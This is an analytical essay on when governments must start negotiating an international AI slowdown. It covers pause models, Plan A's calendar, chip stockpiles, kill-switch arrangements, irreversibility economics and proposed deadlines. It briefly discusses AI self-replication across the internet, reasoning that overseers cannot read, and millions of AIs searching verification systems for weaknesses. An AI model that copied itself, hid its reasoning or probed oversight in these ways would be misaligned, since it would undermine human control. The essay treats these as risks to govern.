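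Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. By month 6.1 the leader would rather race than wait, so the threat of a race can sustain the agreement from then until month 10.4. During the first six months, something else would have to make both sides comply. Sanctions might do so, but the model doesn't include them.

If governments are less worried and put the chance of catastrophe from a full-speed takeoff at 25%, their threat to restart is believable from the beginning. But a pause is then worth less to them, and neither country will pay much to verify it. The agreement holds only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In the model, then, an agreement depends on leaders who are frightened enough to pay to verify a pause but still willing to abandon it if the other side cheats.

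### How much weight the dates can bear

Month 18.9 is Gan's boundary for one set of inputs, not the expected lifetime of a treaty. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The preprint also leaves out several things that could make the date earlier or later. Regular renewals might help countries cooperate for longer, while false alarms might break up an agreement that both sides were keeping. The preprint counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so it omits the danger that inspectors learn too much, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

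A more basic weakness is the assumption that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same scenario, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still complete takeoff first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower therefore benefits from cheating only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for a cyberattack on the leader's data centres.

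The conclusion that the window for an agreement shrinks is better supported than the estimated date. It requires only that compute keeps growing and that more compute speeds up research. A longer takeoff barely changes the conclusion, and the window shrinks in every variant that has one to begin with. If compute stopped growing, the window would not shrink.

The growth rate of compute matters for Plan A, which includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's example, compute quadruples every year. Forethought quotes figures from Plan A in which compute grows by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034. In the middle of that range, compute would take about 57 months to grow as much as it does in the first 18.9 months of Gan's example. On this rough scaling, slower growth could let the agreement work for nearly the full five years.

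### The danger of stored-up chips

Davidson objects to Plan A because chips accumulate before and during that pause. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. Plan A holds back software progress from about 2030, but it lets compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, countries would start racing again with all that compute.

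He uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes a software-driven takeoff about five times as fast. On that estimate, a hundredfold increase in compute by 2033 would make takeoff about 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

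The result depends heavily on that estimate. If quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, 100 times the compute makes research ten times as fast, and the year shrinks to about five weeks. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a similar figure, estimating that one year in 2029 would become perhaps one month in 2033. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that a year can't shrink to a day, because some experiments take a week to give a result however many chips a developer has.

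The objection about experiments is a good reason to doubt the most extreme figure, but it offers diplomats little comfort. Eight weeks after their September summit, the United States and China were still settling the details of a channel for reporting incidents. A five-week takeoff that began at the summit would already have ended.

Algorithms that had been published but banned would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned ones almost immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt a fast takeoff, so each would have more rivals to fear and more reason to move first.

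Davidson doesn't think this necessarily defeats the plan. If a race would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a fast takeoff, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the stored chips could cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Destroying new data centres if the deal fails

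To address this problem, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would let each country disable the data centres that the other had built since signing. The plan calls this arrangement, mentioned earlier, mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he recommends doing this in two ways at once. New chips could require a regular code from the rival country, so American chips would stop working if China stopped sending codes, and vice versa. In case someone bypassed the codes, each country would also build its new data centres abroad, within its rival's reach. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, China could seize the American sites, and the staff would probably wreck the chips first so that China couldn't use them. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure is much less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on data centres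 in Virginia.

The host countries would have to agree to this. Kokotajlo expects some would, in return for money, part-ownership or a say in how AI develops. He isn't committed to Mongolia or Canada as hosts.

One difficulty Davidson sees is that the rival has to detect the breach almost at once, because within several days takeoff might be over, or the cheat might have copied its best models elsewhere. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research activity as it happens is meant to speed up detection. Kokotajlo points out that monthly audits would leave a company a month to work unseen. But Davidson doubts that any detection system would be reliable enough against a government with millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in it.

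The rival also has to destroy the chips quickly, perhaps while fighting troops sent to defend them. This becomes harder if a third power catches up. If Europe had some data centres near the United States and others near China, neither country alone could disable all of them.

Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually destroy a cheating rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage the wronged country from acting, since its rival would destroy its data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the rival could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, that could mean wrecking most of both economies.

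China would have a further reason to hesitate. Davidson reports that under Plan A, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Both countries would keep some chips in protected storage, in the same proportions as before the deal, so if they destroyed everything else, China would fall back to a tenth of the American total. A Chinese leader who discovered an American breach might well prefer joining the race to destroying the chips.

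Davidson thinks one possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would conflict with the principle that humans must be involved in major military operations that use AI. Bessent says Trump and Xi accepted that principle in Shenzhen. A false alarm could also lead the systems to destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked whether the alarm was real.

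### Limiting chips or limiting software

Forethought's alternative is to stop the growth of compute first, by banning new data centres and chip factories, and to let AI improve slowly through better software. Compute would then not build up to a level that could allow a sudden jump in AI progress later. In Gan's model, the response window would also stop shrinking.

The drawback is that software spreads more easily than chips. Any improvement by permitted projects could leak to hidden ones, and the compute needed for a dangerous model would keep falling. Governments would solve the problem of a shrinking response window but worsen the problem of falling limits. Davidson suggests tightening security and favoring methods that work only at large scale, which a small hidden project couldn't use.

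Software progress may also produce AI that is harder to oversee. Large models that write out their reasoning in words are easier to check than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read. Plan A relies on extra compute partly so that developers can keep using models with readable reasoning.

Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would start by limiting chips, because that choice is easier to reverse. A government that changed its mind could build more data centres, though it would take time. Limiting chips later would mean destroying data centres and factories that had become enormously valuable, and their owners would resist.

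This is a strong argument about the order of steps, particularly since nobody has tested the kill switches or found a host country. A ban on new data centres also suits an early agreement, because inspectors can check it with existing methods. But it would require the companies to give up most of their planned construction, so negotiators might take longer to agree on it. MIRI's draft restricts research on both algorithms and more efficient chips, but it allows monitored factories to keep making chips, so compute could still accumulate in declared facilities. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, during which the others could act to remove its means of building superintelligence. This would help only if the country left openly, since one planning a breakout would give no notice.

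## How are the estimates combined into a date?

An agreement comes too late if the start date plus the lead time falls after the point of no return. Since both the lead time and the point of no return are uncertain, a planner can only estimate how likely this is for each possible start date:

**chance of being late = probability that (start date + lead time) falls after the point of no return**

The latest start date is the last one that keeps this chance within the tolerated risk.

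### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to come at the start of 2029, 2031, 2035 or 2046. The lead time has a 25% chance of being one year, a 50% chance of being three and a 25% chance of being five. Assume for now that the lead time does not depend on when the point of no return comes. An agreement that starts working on the day of the point of no return counts as in time.

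If talks start in January 2027, there are three cases.

| Lead time | Chance of this lead time | Agreement works from | Points of no return already passed | Chance of being late in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | January 2028 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 3 years | 50% | January 2030 | 2029 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 years | 25% | January 2032 | 2029 and 2031 | 50% | 12.5% |

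The contributions add up to a 25% chance of being late. The same steps work for other start dates.

| Talks start | Agreement works from | Calculation | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2027, 2029 or 2031 | 25% × 0% + 50% × 0% + 25% × 25% | 6% |
| January 2027 | 2028, 2030 or 2032 | 25% × 0% + 50% × 25% + 25% × 50% | 25% |
| January 2028 | 2029, 2031 or 2033 | 25% × 0% + 50% × 25% + 25% × 50% | 25% |
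| January 2029 | 2030, 2032 or 2034 | 25% × 25% + 50% × 50% + 25% × 50% | 44% |
| January 2031 | 2032, 2034 or 2036 | 25% × 50% + 50% × 50% + 25% × 75% | 56% |
| January 2027, with every lead time halved | Mid-2027, mid-2028 or mid-2029 | 25% × 0% + 50% × 0% + 25% × 25% | 6% |

A government that tolerates a 25% risk could wait until January 2028 to start. One that tolerates only 10% had to start by January 2026. That date has passed, so it can now meet its standard only by cutting the lead times. Cutting each by a third would be just enough.

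Subtracting one average from another would hide this problem. The average point of no return in the example is spring 2035 and the average lead time is three years, so this method gives a start date of spring 2032. A government that started then would have a 69% chance of being late. The 2046 case makes the average several years later, but having a decade to spare in that case does not help in the cases where the agreement comes too late.

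With real forecasts, a planner would have a computer draw a lead time and a point of no return at random, repeat this thousands of times and count how often the agreement came late. The precedents took between three months and 17 years, the estimates for verification equipment run from one to five years, and the forecasts of dangerous capabilities run from 2027 to 2050. With inputs this uncertain, a planner shouldn't read much into the difference between a 40% and a 44% chance of being late.

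### What the simple sum leaves out

The lead time lasts until both the diplomats and the engineers have finished, so on average it is longer than either group's work. Suppose negotiation and engineering each independently take two or four years, with equal chances. Each takes three years on average, but there is a 75% chance that at least one takes four, so the average wait for both is three and a half years. Halving the negotiating time would shorten the average wait by only six months, because governments would still be waiting for the engineers.

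The example also assumes that talks always succeed. If 30% of attempts failed completely, roughly the share among the well-known precedents, a 2027 start would leave a 47.5% chance of no agreement in time (30% + 70% × 25%). Halving the lead times would lower that only to 34%.

The lead time and the point of no return are probably connected too. A public scare might shorten the talks in the futures where AI advances fastest. If the lead time were one year whenever the point of no return came in 2029, and five years whenever it came in 2046, talks started in 2027 would never finish late. But rapid progress might instead make the leading country less willing to sign. If the lead time were three years whenever the point of no return came in 2029, and five years whenever it came in 2031, talks started in 2027 would finish late half the time. The forecasts for lead time and for the point of no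 return, taken separately, are the same in both cases. Planners should therefore ask forecasters how long talks would take if AI became dangerous by 2029, as well as how long they would take in general.

A shock can also leave governments with less time even though it speeds up the talks. Suppose that at the start of 2028 they expect a three-year lead time and a point of no return in 2035, which leaves four years to spare. An accident then cuts the lead time to one year but convinces them that the point of no return will come in 2029, so they have no time to spare.

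The calculation counts every agreement as either in time or late, but a partial agreement can still help. If an early freeze on new data centres delayed each possible point of no return by a year, the chance of being late after a 2027 start would fall from 25% to 6%. Halving every lead time would reduce it by the same amount. Even a late agreement can help in some cases, such as after a model's weights have been stolen.

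### Why irreversible harm favours caution

The calculation gives the chance of being late, but a government must still decide how much of that chance to accept. Environmental economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore. If people may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, preserving it for now has extra value, because they can still develop it later. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

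The numbers in this two-period example are invented. A government can let a company build a powerful AI system now or make it wait for one period. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe and worth 100, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and causes a permanent loss of 300. Waiting reduces the value of a safe system to 90.

| Choice | Result if safe (80%) | Result if dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
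|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn whether it is safe, then decide | +90 | 0 | +72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | +90 | −300 | +12 |

A government that had to choose now between building the system and never building it would build. But waiting is worth 52 more than building now if the government learns in the meantime whether the system is safe. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls this gain the quasi-option value. The gain doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the example only compares averages.

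The gain from delaying AI depends on what people learn from safety research during the delay. If the government learns nothing, waiting is worth 8 less than building now. If tests catch only half of the dangerous systems, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.1 × 300 = 42, which is still better than building now.

Economists apply the same reasoning to business investment, under the name "real options". A company that builds a factory can't get its money back if demand turns out to be low, so the option to build later has value, which the company gives up by building now. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the two theories.

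*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The effect may also be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. For AI, disagreements about how likely and how bad the harm would be could also matter more than the value of waiting.

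### Why sunk costs favour waiting

Governments can't undo all the effects of restricting AI either. Investors would lose money on unfinished data centres, research teams would break up, and the leading country might never regain its lead. These losses are a reason to learn more before restricting AI.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) weighs the two kinds of irreversibility against each other. In its example, a government can spend $2 billion now to stop emissions of a pollutant that builds up in the environment, or wait ten years to decide. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, the government learns whether the damage will be $10 or $30 a year from then on, with equal chances. Acting now is worth $0.5 billion more than never acting, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it.

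But the government can also wait and act only if the damage turns out to be high. Waiting saves $1.33 billion in expected policy costs, because the government may never have to spend the money, but adds $1.24 billion in expected damage. Waiting is therefore slightly better, though not if the pollution lasts longer.

| Case | Policy cost saved by waiting | Damage added by waiting | Better choice |
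|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution decays by 2% a year | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Pollution decays by 1% a year | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| Decay of 2%, but future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |

The last row is surprising because the government has more reason to wait even though the worst outcome is worse than before. Pindyck explains that if the damage turns out to be high, the government will adopt the policy after ten years anyway. Waiting helps if the damage turns out to be low, because the government will have avoided spending the money.

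The comparison with AI doesn't hold here, because a government that waits past a point of no return can't adopt the policy afterwards. Suppose that, if the policy turns out to be needed, there is some chance it will no longer work after ten years. By Pindyck's equations, acting now is better once that chance exceeds about 15%, or about 50% with the wider uncertainty in the last row. So uncertainty about AI can still be a reason to wait, but only if governments are fairly confident they can act later.

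Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that in environmental problems the sunk costs of a policy often matter more than the irreversible damage. Governments can reduce those costs by making a policy easier to reverse. In Pindyck's example, acting now would be better than waiting if the government could recover about three quarters of the $2 billion by cancelling the policy after ten years. Similarly, the parties to an AI agreement could store chips instead of destroying them, or have the agreement expire unless they renewed it, although it might then lapse too soon.

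### The cost of delaying superintelligence

A safe superintelligence might cure fatal diseases, so more people could die if it is delayed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares those deaths with the risk of a catastrophe, considering only the interests of people alive today.

He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes medicine will cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If successful superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

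People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. But Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year (one in 40, because they have 40 years left on average), and 2.5% of the 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch is also about two percentage points. The gain from waiting barely exceeds the loss, so the best delay is only eight months. The table gives the best delays for other cases from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

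| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

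Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore favors getting to that point quickly and pausing before deploying the system widely. In one of his scenarios, AGI takes five years to arrive and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

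Tests during the pause help because developers can launch sooner if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. In the same scenario, if developers don't know the initial risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises the risk.

Negotiations still need to start early despite these results. Bostrom's model assumes that somebody can hold back a finished system for as long as they choose. In a race, a developer could do that only until its rivals caught up, and Bostrom thinks any lead today is only a few months. A pause of one to three years would therefore probably require an international agreement that is ready by the time the system exists.

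Bostrom's short delays also depend on leaving out future generations. He acknowledges this and says other factors matter to the overall decision. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Including future generations could make the best delay much longer. Suppose a planner cares only about whether humanity survives, and the chance of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1% a year. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's equation gives a best delay of 29 years instead of eight months. The 0.1% is illustrative, but any figure well below the model's 2.5% death rate would lengthen the delay a lot.

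### How early rules can backfire

Acting too early can also make it harder to act later. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes before it is useful, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again. Unheeded warnings could have a similar effect if no catastrophe follows, because people would stop believing those who gave them.

A pause could also move development to less cooperative countries or secret programmes. If governments exempted national security, AI work might shift to the armed forces, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. A temporary ban might become permanent, and the organisation that enforced it might become too powerful.

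Bostrom thinks that an international prohibition covering all frontier development could avoid some of these problems, including the shift to military work. But it would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. He is more favourable to a short suspension in which the United States and China stop large training runs and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. The suspension would also have a fairly short lead time, since inspectors already know how to check that chips are switched off.

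Slowing down can also be dangerous. Gan distinguishes between the danger of training a stronger model and the danger of having a model in use. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to make each new model safe, but people also live with each model for longer. In Gan's model, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%, so a pause can soon prevent more danger than it adds if the research continues. This figure is also illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety.

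### Choosing the tolerated risk

A government can now compare the harm of being late with the harm of being early. In the worked example, suppose that limits on AI begin as soon as the agreement works. Any years of limits before the point of no return then count as early.

| Talks start | Chance of being late | Average number of early years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 25% | 5.6 |
| January 2029 | 44% | 4.3 |
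| January 2031 | 56% | 3.3 |

Starting limits in 2029 instead of 2027 avoids an average of 1.3 years of early limits but raises the chance of being late by 19 percentage points. Since 1.3 ÷ 0.19 is about 7, starting in 2027 is better if being late is worse than seven years of early limits.

Being late wouldn't necessarily lead to disaster. If it did one time in ten, the 2027 start would be better only if the disaster were worse than 70 early years of limits. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would say extinction is clearly worse, but someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions might hesitate, because most people alive today would die during those 70 years if the limits held back the medicine he hopes for.

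This comparison undervalues early talks, though, because a government gives up much less by starting talks than by limiting AI. A government that begins negotiating in January 2027 can still decide not to sign, or sign an agreement whose limits begin later, while a government that waits can't recover the lost time. Talks and verification research keep the option of an agreement open. They also carry some risk, because a public push for a pause might draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race.

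The financial cost is small by comparison. Suppose that starting in 2027 instead of 2029 wasted $5 billion on verification equipment that proved unnecessary, but reduced the chance of being late by 19 percentage points. The earlier start would be worth the money if being late cost more than about $27 billion. A government could therefore reasonably tolerate very little risk of starting talks too late, even if it thinks limits on AI would be premature today.

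## Which deadlines have been proposed, and what do they rest on?

The proposed deadlines are hard to compare because the people who set them rarely state a lead time or how much risk they would tolerate. Some want working rules by their date, others want only a framework, and one group gives no date because it wants governments to act at once.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The earliest proposed deadline is the end of 2026. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an international agreement that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. That wording gave governments 15 months to reach an agreement and have its checks working. Among the earlier precedents, only the convention on reporting nuclear accidents entered into force that quickly. The campaign cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention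 as evidence that states can reach such agreements, but those three took between two and 17 years.

The organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, suggested a slower route. Their steps for 2026 end with either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. At the median pace of five years, a treaty whose negotiations began at the end of 2026 would enter into force at the end of 2031. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, describes the goal differently, as a "political agreement" by the end of 2026.

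The organisers chose 2026 because they think waiting would leave less room to intervene. The closest they come to citing a forecast is a Google DeepMind safety evaluation, in which experts thought AI systems might be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. If gaining this ability is the irreversible event, rules that worked by the end of 2026 would arrive before the median but after the earliest date, so a government that met the deadline would still run a considerable risk of being late. The organisers also don't subtract a lead time for talks. If that lead time is five years, talks had to start in 2022 for rules to be ready by 2027.

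The deadline also left little time for verification. According to the post on the OECD's website, inspectors can test compliance with a red line only if it is precisely defined. A ban on self-replication is fairly easy to define, but a ban on "power-seeking" is harder because a system that acquires more computing power may only need it for its assigned task. Once a red line is defined, developers would have to show in advance that their systems will never cross it, and the post concludes that they probably can't do this for many current language models. It recommends requiring the proof anyway, as nuclear regulators do. A government that enforced this strictly would keep many existing products off the market, which would give the companies that sell them a strong incentive to prolong the negotiations.

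### How far governments have got

With about a month left, governments have not agreed on any enforceable red lines for frontier AI. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the summit produced voluntary principles instead. They had also hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce an agreed list in Geneva in July. António Guterres opened that meeting by calling for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Geo News, *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future*, 2026). In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026).

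AI has at least moved up the agenda. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 national statements at the General Assembly in September mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. The same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". That position is hard to reconcile with the kind of agreement the campaign wants, which would have an international body to check compliance.

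Diplomats have also missed a deadline on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's example red lines, even though talks on them began long ago. Guterres wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin in 2026. On 21 November a UN conference in Geneva agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States and pointed out that most countries supported work on a treaty. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had been talking for 14 years. Majority support was not enough without the leading military powers, and an agreement on frontier AI would likewise not be enough without the United States and China.

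Three days later Guterres set another deadline, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI took about two years to negotiate, so one year for a global framework is ambitious. Specific limits would still have to follow.

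The campaign chose its 2026 deadline without knowing when the danger would arrive, so missing it doesn't show that the danger was exaggerated. Its organisers and a third group have since made a more specific request in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is a better basis for a deadline than a long list of red lines because it is one event whose date forecasters already try to estimate.

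### Plan A's calendar

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published the most detailed calendar in July 2026. The announcement, *AI 2040*, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

| Year | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential campaign |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal |
| 2030 | Monitoring is in place; without a deal, superintelligence would arrive this year |
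| 2035 | Development pauses at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Development resumes and leads to superintelligence |

This calendar would give a president who took office in January 2029 between one and two years to negotiate the deal and get the monitoring working, with hardly any safety margin. New START, one of the quickest precedents, took 22 months. Plan A estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, so it would be ready in time only if engineers start before the deal. If it takes five years, as Harack and colleagues estimate, they had to start by 2025.

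Negotiators would also have to agree on how to decide which kinds of AI research to ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A has no procedure for this. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The critic doubts that either country would give its rival the power to destroy its data centres without knowing how the two would resolve such disputes.

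One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure. But somebody would have to negotiate that procedure, and with only two main parties, almost any way of breaking a tie will look unfair to one of them. The negotiations could easily take longer than the time available.

The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. In the scenario, China signs partly because it is falling behind. The critic puts the current US lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in many other industries, so its leaders may not expect to lose. The author who replied conceded that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but thought it would give the United States more reason to sign. Plan A's date therefore depends on the size of the American lead in 2029 and on how each government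 judges it.

A reader commenting on the announcement has a similar doubt about American politics. The plan assumes that by 2028 US leaders will see AI policy as inseparable from competition with China and believe that both countries are racing to superintelligence. The reader thinks most politicians see AI and China as unrelated issues, and that a candidate could outdo rivals by promising to nationalise the AI companies.

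The team doesn't expect its calendar to come true. It gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. They are rough judgements, and Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare. He told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen.

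The 2040 date is the least firm. Astral Codex Ten argues that the slowdown should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, partly because arms-control agreements break down. The START treaties lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A longer slowdown also leaves more time for other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, that better AI might help prevent. These are reasons to set a latest end date for an agreement as well as a latest start date, but not reasons to choose 2040 in particular. The plan would also let the pause continue past 2040 if researchers still didn't know how to make superintelligence safe.

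### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because much of China's progress builds on American progress. Gan's model supports the argument only partly, because the follower still catches up after a year.

A domestic law would change the deadline calculation. It needs no foreign signature and no inspectors that a rival trusts, so its lead time could be much shorter than a treaty's. It could also delay the point of no return, which would give negotiators more time. But Congress or the current administration would have to agree to such a law soon, and neither has shown much interest in slowing AI companies down.

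### A halt as soon as possible

MIRI's draft treaty has no target year. When Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, they believed it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

When the subtraction gives a start date that has already passed, the deadline becomes "as soon as possible." If serious talks had begun on the day Scher and colleagues published, an agreement with a five-year lead time would have started to work in November 2030. That is after the earliest forecast they cite for automated AI research (2028) but before the latest (2033). A year has passed without such talks, so the earliest an agreement could now start to work is late 2031.

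Verifying a halt is more feasible than its urgency suggests, because inspectors can already check that chips are switched off. Checking its restrictions on research would take longer. The compute limits that were strict enough in November 2025 are already too loose, because developers now need less compute to reach the same capabilities, perhaps a third as much on the slowest estimate of this decline.

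### One year, or one or two more

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Red Lines call, put the time left at "maybe a year". This is a personal judgement with no range of error. A year would be enough to sign a short agreement on reporting incidents, or to start counting chips and sealing some of them. Even on the most optimistic published estimate, it would not be enough to set up a system that checks what data centres compute, unless the engineers and the diplomats both finished in record time. If Hinton is right that cooperation must be in place within a year, governments should drop the ambitious agreements and negotiate the crudest one that would help. They have far more choice if he meant only that they must begin within a year.

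Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, named a clearer event. He said the danger could rise sharply in 2027 or 2028, when AI systems become able to do AI research themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. He also warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The first date is far more useful for planning a treaty, because by the second it could be too late to sign one.

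Such dates also change as people repeat them. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, saw a more than 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. In the post that Common Dreams quotes, he wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. A planner who relied on the newspaper would set both the 10% risk and the latest start date about six years too early.

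Amodei's "extra year or two" would delay the point of no return but does not specify its date. Suppose AI research would otherwise be fully automated at the end of 2028, which was Kokotajlo's median estimate in July. A two-year delay would postpone this to the end of 2030, just when an agreement with a four-year lead time would start working if talks began at the end of 2026. A one-year delay would be too short. Amodei's delay could therefore make a treaty possible, but only if it lasted the full two years and governments used all of that time to negotiate.

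The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calls for the US government to back the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. This would shorten the lead time and so allow a later deadline. In the earlier example, preparing the equipment before the treaty instead of after it saved up to four years. That is more than Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down, and it costs companies much less. But a shorter lead time makes no difference if no government decides to negotiate.

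### What a median of 2050 would imply

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as its median date for AGI. If that is the point of no return, a five-year lead time and a one-year margin put the latest start date in 2044. A 17-year lead time, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, puts it in 2032 with the same margin. Either way, engineers would have time to build checks into new chips and wait for those chips to replace the old ones.

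Someone with this forecast would see MIRI's halt as about two decades early, with the benefits of AI lost in the meantime. An agreement signed in 2029 would also have to last a very long time before anyone needed it. But 2044 is based on the median, so waiting until then carries close to a 50% risk of being late. Suppose the same forecaster also saw a 10% chance of AGI before 2035, which is an invented figure but not an extreme one for someone so unsure. A government that tolerated a 10% risk of being late would then have to start talks by 2029, the year of Plan A's deal. A late median is therefore a good argument against halting AI now but a much weaker one against preparing to negotiate.

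### Which dates survive a two-year error

Forecasts of when research will be automated have shifted by a year or more within months, so a useful deadline should still make sense if the danger comes two years earlier or later than expected.

| Proposal | Time allowed for the work | Room to build new checks | If the danger comes two years sooner | If it comes two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
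| Red Lines call, as worded | 15 months | Almost none | Already too late for the forecast it cites | About two more years of margin |
| Plan A | 1–2 years from the 2029 inauguration | Only on its own estimate | Superintelligence arrives before the deal | A comfortable margin |
| MIRI's halt | As little as possible | A halt needs few new checks | Same advice, smaller chance of success | Same advice, better chance |
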